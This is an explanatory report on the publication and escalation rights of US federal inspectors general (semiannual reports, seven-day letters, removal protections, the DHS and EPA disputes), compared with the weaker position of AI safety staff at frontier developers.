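# Publication and escalation rights of inspectors general and AI safety teams

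## Inspectors general, AI safety staff and the audiences they report to

An inspector general (IG) is an official inside a US federal agency who audits and investigates that agency, looking for fraud, waste and mismanagement, and recommends fixes. IGs report to both the agency's head and Congress, and they have legal rights and duties to take their findings beyond the agency's own management. AI safety staff do a partly similar job at frontier developers, the private companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They assess, manage or monitor the risks of those models. They also learn unwelcome things about their employer, but unlike IGs they have few legal rights to tell anyone outside it.

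At both government agencies and AI developers, the people who know about a problem work inside the organization, but some of the people who could force it to fix the problem do not. The comparison has limits, because an agency spends public money under public law, while a developer has competitors, investors and trade secrets.

### Why Congress created the office

Federal agencies had audit and investigation units well before 1978, but these often worked for the managers whose programmes they examined. The model for a more independent office came from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), a primer by the research staff of Congress. Congressional investigators had found widespread inefficiency, mismanagement and weak auditors in that department. A House committee recommended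 putting all its audit and investigation units under one official, who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programmes. Congress created that position by law in 1976 and a similar one at the new Department of Energy in 1977. The Inspector General Act of 1978 (the IG Act, now chapter 4 of title 5 of the US Code) initially provided for 12 inspectors general (IGs).

The Senate committee behind the bill objected to the conflict of interest in letting officials command the auditors of their own programmes. House Oversight Democrats quote the committee on the "natural tendency" of administrators to protect the programmes they run. Even honest managers have that tendency, so Congress changed the reporting line instead of simply asking for better managers. Time's *Federal Watchdogs Under Fire* reports that virtually all the agencies testified against the draft.

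### Reporting to two masters

The U.S. Code's *Title 5* puts each IG under the "general supervision" of the agency head, or of the next officer in rank if the head delegates the task. Nobody else in the agency may supervise the IG. This supervision is limited, because neither officer may stop the IG from starting, carrying out or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena. The Congressional Research Service notes an exception for national security at some agencies. IGs also hire their own staff and have direct access to the agency's records.

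Inspectors general (IGs) also report to Congress. One stated purpose of the office is to keep both the agency head and Congress "fully and currently informed" about problems and about progress in fixing them. To that end, IGs must report every six months, send an urgent letter about particularly serious problems, and post audits online. Congress does not manage IGs from day to day, and a committee cannot vote to fire one. But Congress can request a review or require one by statute, and it controls IG funding. The President's budget must show Congress both the amount the IG originally requested and the amount the President proposes, plus the IG's comments if the lower figure would substantially inhibit the work.

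An inspector general (IG) reports to both the agency and Congress, an arrangement that is uncomfortable by design. The IG needs enough goodwill inside the agency for managers to act on recommendations, and enough distance from it for Congress to believe the findings. *The Case for More Independent and Effective Inspectors General* (Eichenthal, Lang and Feldman, 2026) traces the long bipartisan support for IGs to a sense that they report as much to Congress as to the executive branch. (Lang is the inspector general of New York State.) The sense that they answer to both is under strain, and *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* (Lerner, 2026) describes IGs as caught between the executive branch's priorities and their independence under the statute.

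In a February 2026 letter, the general counsel of the Department of Homeland Security asked the department's IG office for a list of its open audits and investigations, and suggested that the Secretary had authority to shut investigations down. This account comes from Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, a severe critic of the administration. The general rule in Title 5 forbids the Secretary from shutting down IG investigations, so a claim to that authority would probably have to rest on the national security exception.

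### Who appoints IGs and who can remove them

As of July 2026 there were 70 statutory IGs, whose offices are established by law rather than by an agency's own decision. The President nominates 35 of them, subject to Senate confirmation, and agency heads appoint the other 35. The law calls for all of them to be chosen for their integrity and skill in fields such as auditing, law or investigation, without regard to political affiliation. Eichenthal and colleagues cite a count of more than 14,000 people employed in the offices in fiscal year 2024. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, estimates that the average Cabinet department's IG office has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026).

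The rules on removal follow the rules on appointment, as the Congressional Research Service sets them out:

| IGs | Who appoints | Who can remove | What Congress must receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cabinet departments and larger agencies (33) | President, with Senate consent | President | Written reasons, 30 days ahead |
| CIA and the Intelligence Community (2) | President, with Senate consent | President | Advance notice, to the intelligence committees only |
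| Smaller bodies such as boards and commissions (30) | Agency head | Agency head; where a board is the head, two-thirds of its members | Written reasons, 30 days ahead |
| Legislative branch agencies (5) | Agency head | Agency head; for the Capitol Police, a unanimous board | Written reasons, with no express rule on advance notice |

The Postal Service, which is grouped with the smaller bodies, has stricter rules. Its inspector general can be removed only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and only if at least seven of the nine postal governors and three members of a separate commission agree in writing.

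People have long argued over which method of appointment makes an IG more independent. Gary Kepplinger, then general counsel of the Government Accountability Office (Congress's own auditor), held that independence grows with the distance between the appointing authority and the body under audit. On that view, an IG picked by the agency head is less independent, and Time likewise describes such IGs as closer to internal auditors. Eleanor Hill, a former Defense Department IG, suggested to the magazine that more oversight by that department's IG might have averted the scandal over domestic wiretapping by the National Security Agency (NSA). Her claim can't be tested, and it favors an office she once held. Congress later acted in line with the same view, however, when it moved the NSA's IG from the agency-appointed group to the presidentially appointed one in 2014. The objection to presidential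 appointment is that it brings in politics and can leave the post vacant for long periods while the Senate deliberates.

An IG who can lose the job over a report has a reason not to write it. Congress has required 30 days' notice of a removal since 2008, and since 2022 the notice has had to contain a "substantive rationale" with detailed reasons specific to the case. Neither rule lets Congress veto a removal, so the protection is limited. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) says the purpose is an orderly handover that gives Congress time to see how a removal would affect ongoing investigations. The acting IG must also tell Congress, within 15 days of the removal, what the office was working on.

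For decades, custom protected IGs more than the statute did. President Reagan removed all 15 sitting IGs when he took office in 1981, and members of both parties complained. After that, new Presidents left sitting IGs in place until January 2025, when President Trump dismissed a large group without notice. Eight of them sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the judge concluded that the President had almost undoubtedly violated the IG Act but refused to reinstate them, partly because he could send Congress the required notice and remove them again 30 days later. On that reasoning, the law guarantees most IGs only an explanation and 30 more days in office, and a court might not reinstate them even for those 30 days.

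The half of IGs whom agencies appoint may be more exposed to removal than before. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the President can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*, 2026). The ruling was not about IGs, but a President who can replace a commission's members at will can, in time, find members willing to replace its IG.

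### Safety staff at a frontier developer

No single office at an AI company corresponds to an IG, as safety work is spread over several teams. Some staff test models before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Others research whether models do what their developers intend, or monitor models in use for misuse and misbehaviour. A policy group usually writes the company's safety framework, which sets out the safeguards required at each level of risk, and somebody has to decide whether a given model meets it.

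AI safety staff are employees. Their managers set their tasks and pay, decide how much computing power they get for tests, and can reassign or dismiss them. No law like the IG Act covers them. A chief executive can generally order a safety test to stop, and the tester cannot subpoena another team's records. Many developers deliberately recruit people who worry about AI risk, and a manager may want bad news early. But the arrangement depends on the manager wanting it, and Congress tried to remove that dependence from federal auditing in 1978.

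Audiences outside management differ in what they can do with a finding. A company's board can question executives, hire outside investigators, delay a release or replace the chief executive. But the board is part of the company, meets periodically, and gets much of its information from management, though some boards have committees for safety matters. A regulator has the powers a statute gives it, which may include demanding documents and imposing fines. If it has no jurisdiction over a problem, it can do little except pass the finding to others.

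The public cannot order anyone to act, but customers can leave, outside researchers can check the work, and reporters and legislators can start asking questions. Once a finding is public, no single recipient can suppress it, as a board or regulator could if it received the finding privately. Publication also cannot be undone, and a report on an unrepaired weakness may help an attacker. That risk is the usual argument for letting someone remove sensitive details first.

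### Rights, duties and five questions

An escalation right is a right to take a finding to a higher or outside authority, such as a board, a regulator or a legislature. A publication right is a right to release a finding to the public without the consent of the body it concerns. People often use words like "transparency" or "speaking out" for both, which obscures the fact that someone can have one right without the other. An employee may be free to write to a regulator and still face a lawsuit for posting the same memo online. An outside evaluator's contract might permit a public report but give no access to the board.

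It also matters whether the watchdog holds a right or the organisation owes a duty. If a law obliges a company to report certain incidents, the company decides in the first instance whether an event qualifies, and a safety researcher who disagrees gains no channel from that law alone. A researcher who holds a right to report can use it even when the company disagrees, but doing so takes courage. The IG Act mostly avoids this choice by requiring both the IG to report and the agency head to pass the report on. The IG's duty also provides a defence, because an IG who reports a serious problem can tell an angry Secretary that the law required it. An employee who is merely permitted to report can't say this, and colleagues will know that the employee chose to make trouble.

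Five questions bring out how any such arrangement works in practice:

1. Who decides that a finding must go out?
2. Who carries it?
3. Who may edit or delay it?
4. Who receives it?
5. What follows if the recipient does nothing?

At a hypothetical pension agency, the IG's auditors find that a faulty program has been sending payments to closed bank accounts for a year, and that senior managers knew. The IG judges the problem particularly serious and immediately reports it to the agency head, who must send the report to Congress, unaltered, within seven calendar days. The committees that receive it may hold a hearing or ignore it, since no law requires them to act. But the IG must also post the finished audit on the office's own website, where pensioners and reporters can read it, within three days of giving it to the agency head. If the agency doesn't fix the fault, the IG lists the unmet recommendation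 again in the next six-monthly report.

In a hypothetical case, a tester at an AI developer finds, ten days before a model's release, that a filter against requests for help with biological weapons fails about one time in ten when the user writes in Tagalog. She tells her manager, who decides whether the result goes to the release review and presents it there as two lines in a longer summary. Before the review, a product lead may ask for a second round of tests and a company lawyer may soften the wording, and neither breaks any rule by doing so. The executive who runs the review judges the risk acceptable, and the model is released on schedule. The tester can raise the matter again with a director, if company policy allows it, or with a regulator, if a statute covers the subject and protects her. She can also publish, but she would risk her job and a claim for breach of contract. If a state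 law requires a report of such failures, the company must file it, and its lawyers will be the first to decide whether a failure rate of one in ten must be reported.

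## The semiannual report to Congress

The semiannual report is the most routine channel between an IG and Congress. It covers six months of the IG's work, and the IG must write it whether or not anything has gone wrong. The channel is slow, but the IG must use it to report not only the agency's failings in running its programmes but also how the agency has treated the IG's office and which finished work the public has never seen.

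### From the IG's desk to the public

Section 405 of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires the IG to give the agency head a report on October to March by 30 April, and a report on April to September by 31 October. The agency head then has 30 days to send each report to the relevant committees of Congress, along with a companion report. The companion contains any comments the agency head wants to make, tables of the money the agency recovered or wrote off after past audits, and reasons for any unfinished work on older ones. Within 60 days of sending the reports to Congress, the agency head must also make copies available to anyone who asks, "at a reasonable cost". The Congressional Research Service notes that IG offices now routinely post the reports online.

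The Congressional Research Service also writes that the IG's report "must remain unaltered" on its way to Congress. Section 405 does not use that phrase, but it has much the same effect. It puts the agency head's comments in a separate document and provides that nothing in the IG Act permits anyone to withhold information from Congress, apart from certain tax records. An agency head who objects to a paragraph can respond to it but would struggle to find any authority to delete it.

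The two sources differ on the deadline for making the report public. The Congressional Research Service counts 60 days from when the agency head receives the report, which would make an October report public by 30 December. Under the statute, which governs, the 60 days start when the agency head sends the report to Congress, so the deadline is 29 January. The difference matters most when an agency head sends the report to Congress late, because the statutory deadline for making it public then moves back too.

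Suppose an IG's auditors discover on 1 April that a regional office has been paying contractors without checking their invoices. The problem is real, but not grave enough for an urgent letter. If everyone takes all the time the law allows, the dates are these:

| Step | Latest date | Days since discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors find the problem | 1 April | 0 |
| Reporting period ends | 30 September | 182 |
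| IG gives the report to the agency head | 31 October | 213 |
| Agency head sends it to Congress | 30 November | 243 |
| Agency head makes it public | 29 January | 303 |

Congress waits eight months to learn about the invoices, and the public waits ten. The deadlines run from the end of the reporting period, regardless of when the auditors discover a problem. If they had found the same invoices on 30 September, Congress would have known within about two months and the public within four.

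Most offices have published faster than this. The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that Cabinet departments' reports from 2020 to 2024 became public an average of 53 days after the reporting period ended, although the law allows about 120. At that pace, the public would read about the invoices in late November.

### What the IG must put in it

The main text of section 405 gives an outdated list of the report's required contents. Congress amended the IG Act on 23 December 2022, as part of the annual defense bill. Four days later, a separate law moved the Act into title 5 but restated it as it had stood in October 2021, so the amendments appear only in the notes beneath the section. IG offices still follow the amendments. For example, the Justice Department's office of inspector general (DOJ OIG) uses the amended numbering in the index to its *Semiannual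 Report to Congress* for October 2025 to March 2026. The amendments cut the list of contents from 22 items to 16 but left the deadlines unchanged.

The first item on the amended list covers the significant problems the office found and its recommendations about them. The second covers every recommendation from earlier periods that the agency has not finished carrying out, with the savings the IG thinks it would bring.

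The report must also cover certain "management decisions", the agency's formal responses to an audit's findings. The old list required the IG to report any significant management decision that the IG disagreed with. The 2022 amendments replaced that item with a more neutral one, which covers decisions the agency made during the reporting period about earlier reports. An IG can still include a disagreement, because the list is only a minimum, but can no longer cite a specific duty to do so if the agency asks why it is there.

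The reporting duty is unusually specific about retaliation against whistleblowers. The IG must describe each instance in detail, give information about the official found responsible, and report what consequences, if any, the agency "actually imposed". If the agency settled with that official, the agency head must disclose the settlement in the companion report, even if it has a confidentiality clause. Without that rule, an agency could use a confidential settlement to keep the outcome from Congress.

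### Obstruction and secrecy as findings

If an agency refuses to hand over a programme's records, its IG may be unable to show that the programme is failing. Readers of the IG's published work would notice only that an audit was missing.

Section 405 requires the IG's semiannual report to describe in detail any attempt to interfere with the office's independence. The statute's examples include budget limits designed to weaken the office, resistance to its oversight, and refusals or significant delays in giving it information, together with the agency's justification. When an agency unreasonably refuses a request for information, the IG must also report the refusal to the agency head and summarise that complaint in the semiannual report.

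The IG must also describe in detail the circumstances of every audit, inspection and evaluation that the office closed without disclosing it to the public, and of every undisclosed closed investigation of a senior government employee. This binds the IG as well as the agency, since an IG might also prefer to hide an awkward review. The public version omits classified details, but members of Congress can ask for them. For contract audits, the IG must mark each redaction in a public annex of significant findings and send the relevant committees an unredacted copy within seven days.

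Both rules have gaps. The secrecy rule covers only closed work, so it leaves out audits that have stalled for lack of data. An IG can still report a stalled audit as interference, but one who fears dismissal or hopes to negotiate access quietly may prefer a milder term. Congress set a stricter test for the IG of the Intelligence Community, who must certify in each report whether the office has had "full and direct access to all information" relevant to its work. Concealing a refusal would therefore mean signing a false statement.

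### A blank entry at Justice, a long list at Homeland Security

DOJ OIG reported no retaliation, interference or undisclosed work in its semiannual report for October 2025 to March 2026. The index at the back lists each statutory item with either a page number or the words "Nothing to Report", and these three are all marked "Nothing to Report".

A blank entry like this is weak evidence that all was well, because the office may have met interference and chosen not to describe it as such. A sceptic might give the blank even less weight because an acting IG designated by the President led the office for about three of the six months, though nothing in the report suggests that anyone left something out. The entry is still useful because it commits the office in writing. If evidence of obstruction during those months emerges later, Congress can ask why the entry was blank.

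The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the opposite case. Its IG, Cuffari, summarised his semiannual report for April to September 2024 in *From the Desk of Inspector General* (2025), a bulletin for Congress. The report described the department delaying or denying his office access to information, including 16 instances that directly affected its legally required work. Cuffari gave the report to the department on 31 October 2024, the last permitted day. The department had 30 days to send it to Congress but took 77, sending it on 16 January 2025.

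The department was 47 days late in forwarding a report that accused it of withholding information. Cuffari did not allege that the department delayed the report because of its contents, and the dates alone cannot prove that it did. Section 405 sets no penalty for lateness. Outsiders can tell who was responsible for this delay only because Cuffari published both dates. When a report just appears late on a website, they cannot tell whether the IG was slow to write it or the agency head was slow to forward it.

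The conflict got worse, and on 2 March 2026 Cuffari wrote directly to the leaders of three congressional committees, outside the semiannual timetable, that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office. Senator Peters (2026), the senior Democrat on one of the committees, attached the letter to one of his own. Cuffari's letter lists 11 refusals of access. One component of the department had revoked the office's access to an immigration enforcement database after about ten years. Another would not complete the last formality for access to a secret intelligence programme, though the agency that owned the data had approved it. According to Cuffari, this delayed a review of how the Secret Service receives, shares and acts on intelligence about threats to the people it protects. His office had opened that review after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

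Some entries on the list are less clear-cut. The Transportation Security Administration gave auditors extracts from a passenger-screening database but refused them direct access, and the auditors replied that they could not validate the extracts. A manager could reasonably worry about giving outsiders a permanent login to a sensitive system, and an auditor could reasonably refuse to rely on data that the audited body had selected. According to Raw Story, the department believed that Cuffari had failed to supply necessary information and had acted in "bad faith" by going to Congress.

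Cuffari's legal position looks stronger. His letter lists only two grounds for refusing an IG records. One is a statute that expressly limits the IG's access. The other is the national security exception, which lets the Secretary restrict or end sensitive work. To use it, the Secretary must notify the IG in writing with reasons, and the IG must then tell the President and Congress. Cuffari wrote that no Secretary had ever sent him such a notice, and that the department's lawyer had cited no statute limiting his access.

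The letter was also much faster than the semiannual report. Eight of the 11 requests dated from April to September 2025, and the Partnership for Public Service found that the semiannual report for those months took nine months to reach the public. The committees had the list in March. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, cited the IG's complaint when he told Secretary Kristi Noem why he had called for her resignation. The semiannual report is a minimum requirement, so an IG with urgent information for Congress need not wait for April or October.

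### Recommendations that stay open

An IG can recommend changes but cannot order them, so the IG's main way to press an agency after an audit is to list the recommendations it has not finished. A separate law gives the agency head six months from the date of an audit report to decide on its findings, and 12 months from that date to finish acting on them. If the agency misses the 12-month limit, the IG must list the unfinished action in every semiannual report until it is complete.

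At the end of March 2026, the Justice Department had 565 open recommendations, some of which the IG ranked as priorities. In one of these, from October 2021, the IG asked the Bureau of Prisons for a plan to move to fully digital security cameras. In another, from July 2021, the IG asked the FBI to tell its employees more precisely when they must contact local police about crimes against children. That recommendation followed the FBI's mishandling of sexual abuse allegations against Larry Nassar, a former USA Gymnastics physician. Repeated listing kept it in view, but the IG didn't close it until April 2026, nearly five years after issuing it.

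Government Executive's *Agencies Found to Be Ignoring IGs to the Tune of $87 Billion* (2016) reported on a 2016 Senate staff review of open IG recommendations across the government. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had the most, with 2,100 recommendations worth more than $5 billion in unrealised savings, and a dozen dated from before 2001. Senator Chuck Grassley called on Congress to withhold from each non-compliant agency the amount its IG said it could have saved.

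Of the Justice Department's 565 open recommendations, 456 were "resolved", which means that the agency and the IG had agreed on a remedy that the agency had yet to complete. Only five were "unresolved". "Ignoring" is therefore too strong a word for much of this backlog. The savings are the IGs' estimates, and an agency may never realise them in full. Under Grassley's proposal, an agency would lose money based on these estimates, which would give it a good reason to dispute every figure.

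Still, the complaint about slowness is hard to dismiss. The Mercatus Center's congressional testimony, *Implementing Solutions*, similarly argued that data on how agencies carry out recommendations lack transparency, that agencies often fail to act on time, and that accountability is too lax. Congress has tried a firmer rule for five financial bodies, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their heads must either act on a deficiency the IG identifies or certify to both houses of Congress that no action is necessary.

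### Late, long and full of dollar totals

Critics can fault the semiannual report for its lateness, its length and its fixation on money, and the evidence is strongest for lateness. For April to September 2025, the average Cabinet department's report took 106 days to become public, twice the earlier average. A 43-day government shutdown probably explains part of the delay, because it fell in the weeks when offices prepare these reports. DOE OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress for Period Ending Sept. 30, 2025* (2025), from the Energy Department's IG, still came out on 1 December. Commerce OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress, September 2025* (2026) followed on 5 January, and DOJ OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) also appeared that month. The Justice Department's companion document, *The Attorney General's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026), is dated 29 January, two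 months after the usual deadline for sending both documents to Congress.

Even an average of 106 days is within the roughly 120 that the law allows, so the typical wait could double without exceeding the limit. DHS did exceed it, with a report about five months overdue. The IG's office blamed shutdowns, and the next report was still missing in mid-August 2026. Elsewhere, delays had mostly returned to normal by then. GAO OIG's *Fall 2026 Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), from the small office that audits Congress's own auditor under a separate statute, came out on 12 November.

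The complaint that semiannual reports are too long is weaker than it used to be. Congress kept adding to what the reports must contain, starting with the 1988 amendments, which required a list of every audit report. The 2022 amendments cut the requirements and let an IG link to material already online instead of reprinting it. The Justice Department's report for the period ending March 2026 is 48 pages long.

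The emphasis on money comes from the statute. Section 405 defines several kinds of dollar figure, such as "questioned costs", meaning spending that may have broken a rule, lacked documents or served no reasonable purpose. These totals are easy to add up and quote, but they leave out much of what an IG is supposed to do. In January 2026 the Justice Department's IG found that FBI security investigators had asked employees vague and overly broad questions, with too little guidance about intruding on activities the Constitution may protect. That finding has no dollar value, so the audit division's total of $487,192 in questioned costs doesn't reflect it.

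The strongest argument for the semiannual report is that it comes out on fixed dates, in a form that people can compare from year to year. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in August 2024 Grassley and Representative Barry Loudermilk accused Alejandro Mayorkas, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, of repeatedly obstructing the department's IG. Their evidence included every semiannual report from the office since September 2021, all of which had documented problems with access. This record was harder to dismiss as a misunderstanding than a single letter about one refusal would have been. Grassley and Loudermilk are Republicans who were criticising a Democratic administration, but a Democratic senator also publicised the same IG's complaints under a Republican one.

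An agency head can delay the report, as DHS did, but cannot lawfully cancel it. Because the law sets the due dates, a missing report is also easy to notice, and the Partnership for Public Service could calculate how late the DHS reports were.

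## The seven-day letter for particularly serious problems

When an IG becomes aware of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies" in how the agency runs its programmes, section 405 of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires the IG to report them to the agency head immediately, rather than wait for the next semiannual report. The agency head then has seven calendar days to send the report to the relevant committees of Congress, and may attach comments. Officials call this a seven-day letter. It can cut Congress's wait from as much as eight months to about a week, but IGs almost never used it in the years that Congress's auditors have counted.

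### Who decides and who delivers

Section 405 begins by defining seven terms, including "unsupported cost" and "senior Government employee", but it does not define "particularly serious" or "flagrant". It gives no dollar amount, examples or measure of harm. The IG decides whether a problem qualifies, because the duty to report begins when the IG becomes aware of such a problem. An agency head who thinks the matter trivial must still forward the report, and can say so only in the comments.

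A vague threshold helps an IG who wants to send a letter, because the agency can't easily prove that the problem falls short of it. It helps an IG who would rather not send one just as much, because nobody can point to a specific standard that the problem met.

The agency head carries the letter, even when it concerns the head's own decisions or closest aides. There is something to be said for this. The head has to read the letter and take a position on it, and the committees get the agency's side at the same time as the IG's. The obvious drawback is that the messenger may have the most to lose from the message. According to the Congressional Research Service, the head must pass the letter on unaltered, but as with the semiannual report, there is no penalty for sending it late or keeping it. (In 2019 an acting agency head withheld an intelligence complaint that came under a similar seven-day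 rule.)

The seven-day deadline applies only to the agency head. The IG must act "immediately", but an IG who spends three months gathering proof can say they became aware of the problem only at the end of that period. State deadlines for reporting AI incidents raise a similar question about when the time limit begins.

Section 405 does not require anyone to publish the seven-day letter, although it does require this for the semiannual report. The IG may choose to publish the letter, subject to the usual limits on classified material and open criminal investigations. Most IGs must send these letters, but the laws governing the IGs of the Capitol Police and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) do not expressly require it.

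In 2022 Congress created a second version of the letter, for problems inside an IG's own office. A committee made up mostly of IGs handles allegations of misconduct against their colleagues. If its chair learns of a particularly serious problem in an IG's office, the chair must report it immediately to that IG. The IG then has seven days to send the report to the President, Congress and the agency head, with any comments. As with the original letter, the law doesn't define "particularly serious", and the head of the office with the problem must send the report.

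### One letter in three years

GAO has twice checked whether IGs use the seven-day letter and found that they rarely do. It reported in 1999 that no IG had sent one between January 1990 and April 1998. GAO's *Inspectors General* (2011) reports that only one of 62 IGs surveyed had used the letter in fiscal years 2008 to 2010.

The two counts leave out the period from May 1998 to September 2007, and they stop in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's 2026 account of the letter gives no newer figure, so the current rate may be different.

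The one letter in the survey dates from 6 May 2009. An IG objected to the terms of an agency's settlement with a grantee and delivered a report to the agency's acting head. The acting head sent it to the chairs of many committees on 12 May, one day before the deadline. GAO adds that members of Congress took an interest and that the President resolved the issues.

GAO does not name the IG, but the date and the dispute identify him as Gerald Walpin of the Corporation for National and Community Service, the agency that runs AmeriCorps. The grantee was St. HOPE Academy, a Sacramento nonprofit whose founder, Kevin Johnson, had since become the city's mayor. Walpin's office had accused the nonprofit of misusing AmeriCorps money. Under the settlement, St. HOPE agreed to repay about half of its grant, and Johnson became eligible for federal funds again. Walpin thought these terms were far too lenient.

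On 11 June, 36 days after the letter, President Obama told Congress that he was removing Walpin, and explained only that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in him. When senators asked for more, a White House lawyer wrote that Walpin had seemed confused at a board meeting on 20 May and had worked from home against the board's wishes. The acting US attorney in Sacramento had also complained about his conduct in the St. HOPE case, though the IGs' disciplinary committee later closed that complaint without further action. Walpin denied that he was unfit and said the White House was punishing him for his reports. He sued to get his job back, but in January 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against him, holding that the President's short explanation met the law's minimal requirement to give reasons.

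The timing fits both Walpin's version and the White House's, because the board meeting also fell between the letter and the removal. Congress has required a "substantive rationale" since 2022, which would make such a thin explanation harder to defend now. An IG who remembers Walpin may well hesitate before sending a letter, but his case can't explain why IGs sent none for most of the 1990s.

### The EPA letter of October 2019

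A later letter is much better documented. Charles Sheehan, the acting IG of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote to its Administrator, Andrew Wheeler, about Wheeler's chief of staff, Ryan Jackson, who was refusing to cooperate with two inquiries.

One was an audit that House Democrats had requested in 2017. According to Roll Call's *EPA IG*, they wanted to know whether Jackson had pressed Deborah Swackhamer, who chaired an EPA scientific board, to stick to "talking points" at a congressional hearing. Jackson had obtained an advance copy of her testimony, and the auditors wanted to know who gave it to him. The other was a personnel investigation for which agents wanted a second interview.

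The sequence up to 29 October comes from the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Seven Day Letter* (2019), which sets out each refusal by date:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2019 | Jackson ends an interview with investigators before they have finished |
| 3 October | He tells auditors he will not say where he got the testimony |
| 9 October | He refuses a second interview unless investigators tell him the subject, and writes "do not contact me further" |
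| 15–16 October | The IG's staff ask Wheeler and a senior deputy to order Jackson to cooperate |
| 18 October | Sheehan meets the deputy and the general counsel, and offers minor accommodations |
| 21 October | Jackson again declines to name his source, and offers to answer the investigators in writing |
| 24 October | Sheehan emails Wheeler the whole letter in draft, with a deadline of 28 October |
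| 29 October | Sheehan sends the final letter |
| 5 November | Wheeler forwards it to Congress with a legal memo from the general counsel |
| 7 November | The IG's office publishes a rebuttal of the memo |
| 10 December | The IG's office issues its audit report |
| 12 December | Three House committee chairs write to Wheeler |
| 18 December | Jackson sits for the second interview |
| 16 January 2020 | Sheehan tells the committees how the two refusals ended |

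Wheeler took all seven days the law allowed. But most of the delay came before that period began, because Jackson had walked out of the first interview 97 days before Sheehan sent the letter. In the last weeks of those 97 days, Sheehan's office went over Jackson's head, first in writing and then in person, and warned that a seven-day letter might follow.

The draft of 24 October was Sheehan's last warning, and it gave Wheeler a chance to avoid a seven-day letter. If Jackson had answered within four days, there might have been no letter to forward to Congress. Congress might then not have heard about the refusals until the next semiannual report, and anyone counting seven-day letters would have found none at the EPA that year.

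Jackson had a case, though not an especially good one. According to Government Executive's *IG Warns of 'Ruinous' Relationship With EPA Over Failures to Cooperate*, he wrote to Wheeler that he had met the IG's office at least 27 times since 2017. He had also dealt with hundreds of personnel matters and wanted to know which one to prepare for. The investigators replied that he had no right to advance notice but could expect much the same topics as in July. Investigators have good reason to withhold their questions, because a witness who knows them can rehearse or compare notes. Telling him the general subject would have been less risky, and they eventually did so.

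#### The general counsel's rebuttal

The agency used its right to comment to dispute the IG's powers in general. Matthew Leopold, the EPA's general counsel, argued in the memo that the Administrator decides what counts as an adequate response to an IG's request, and that the IG Act does not authorise IGs to conduct oral interviews. He also suggested that an audit about testimony to Congress might breach the separation of powers. On the facts, he wrote that talks with Jackson were still "in progress" and that Wheeler had offered more interviews, but the IG would not hold back the letter. The IG's office answered that there had been no progress "whatsoever".

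Leopold's point about interviews has some basis in the text of the IG Act, because the IG's right of access covers records and other "materials", and the name of Jackson's source may not have been written down anywhere. But the Act separately lets IGs request "information or assistance" and take sworn statements, as the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Chairs to Wheeler* (2019) points out. The agency must comply "insofar as is practicable", and giving a name seems practicable. Sheehan had also cited two appeals court decisions that let the IG decide when and how to investigate. On Leopold's reading, the agency under investigation would decide how much cooperation was enough, which would largely defeat the purpose of having an IG.

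#### What Congress did, and what Jackson did

The letter went to five committees, three in the House and two in the Senate. The three House chairs, all Democrats during a Republican administration, replied 37 days after Wheeler forwarded it. They told him to withdraw the memo and instruct all staff to cooperate, and asked for a briefing by 20 December.

By then the IG's office had issued its audit report, which found that Jackson had broken the IG Act by withholding the name and that the auditors could not complete their work without it. An EPA spokeswoman called the report "hyperbolic". A spokesman for the IG told Roll Call that the law had no specific enforcement mechanism for such a violation and that it was up to Congress whether to act.

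The letter had mixed results. Bogardus (2020), in *Clash with IG over chief of staff cools down*, reported that Jackson "reengaged" after the letter and gave the interview after a month of talks about conditions. He learned the agents' names and the general subject beforehand, but did not get the questions in advance or have an EPA lawyer in the room. Sheehan considered his cooperation with the investigation complete, though far from timely. Jackson never told the auditors who had given him the testimony. The EPA stood by Leopold's memo and declared the matter closed, but a newly arrived IG planned to review it.

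The letter probably did help to produce the interview. The talks lasted a month and ended on 18 December, so they must have begun around the middle of November, after Sheehan's office had published the letter on 6 November but well before the House chairs wrote. It is harder to tell whether Jackson was responding to the publicity, the prospect of trouble in Congress or pressure from Wheeler. He told Bogardus that he just wanted it to be over. The letter failed on the audit question, where he could hold out without obvious consequences.

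### Settled quietly, or never reported

According to GAO, seven-day letters are rare because IGs and agencies generally settle serious problems before a letter becomes necessary. A House committee that reviewed the IG Act's first ten years in 1988 similarly found that IGs saw the letter as a last resort to force an agency to act. As Sheehan's draft shows, the prospect of sending Congress an embarrassing letter can give an agency head a reason to fix the problem first.

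Under section 405, the duty to report arises when the IG becomes aware of the problem, with no exception for problems that the agency promises to fix or has already fixed, so the letter is not reserved as a last resort. If an official steals $5 million and then repays it, the theft is no less serious, and Congress may want to know how it happened. Because "particularly serious" is undefined, an IG could argue that a quickly repaired problem never met the threshold, but this reading adds a requirement that the problem be unresolved, which Congress did not include.

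Representative Darrell Issa, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, attacked the practice in a letter to 73 IGs on 3 August 2012. As Federal News Network reported, Issa argued that IGs were using the prospect of a letter to pressure agency leaders, which left Congress "in the dark". His main example was the General Services Administration, which had held an $800,000 regional conference in Las Vegas. The agency's IG had been investigating the conference for almost a year before Congress heard about it, and by then the press had the story as well. Issa asked each IG how many seven-day letters the office had sent since January 2009, and which serious problems it had never reported to Congress.

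The Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2012) replied three weeks later that it had sent no such letters and knew of no serious or flagrant problem that Congress had not heard about. Its IG, Calvin Scovel, said the office had communicated with Congress in other ways, giving testimony or statements at 31 hearings since January 2009, regularly briefing committee staff, and sending them a monthly list of new audits and investigations.

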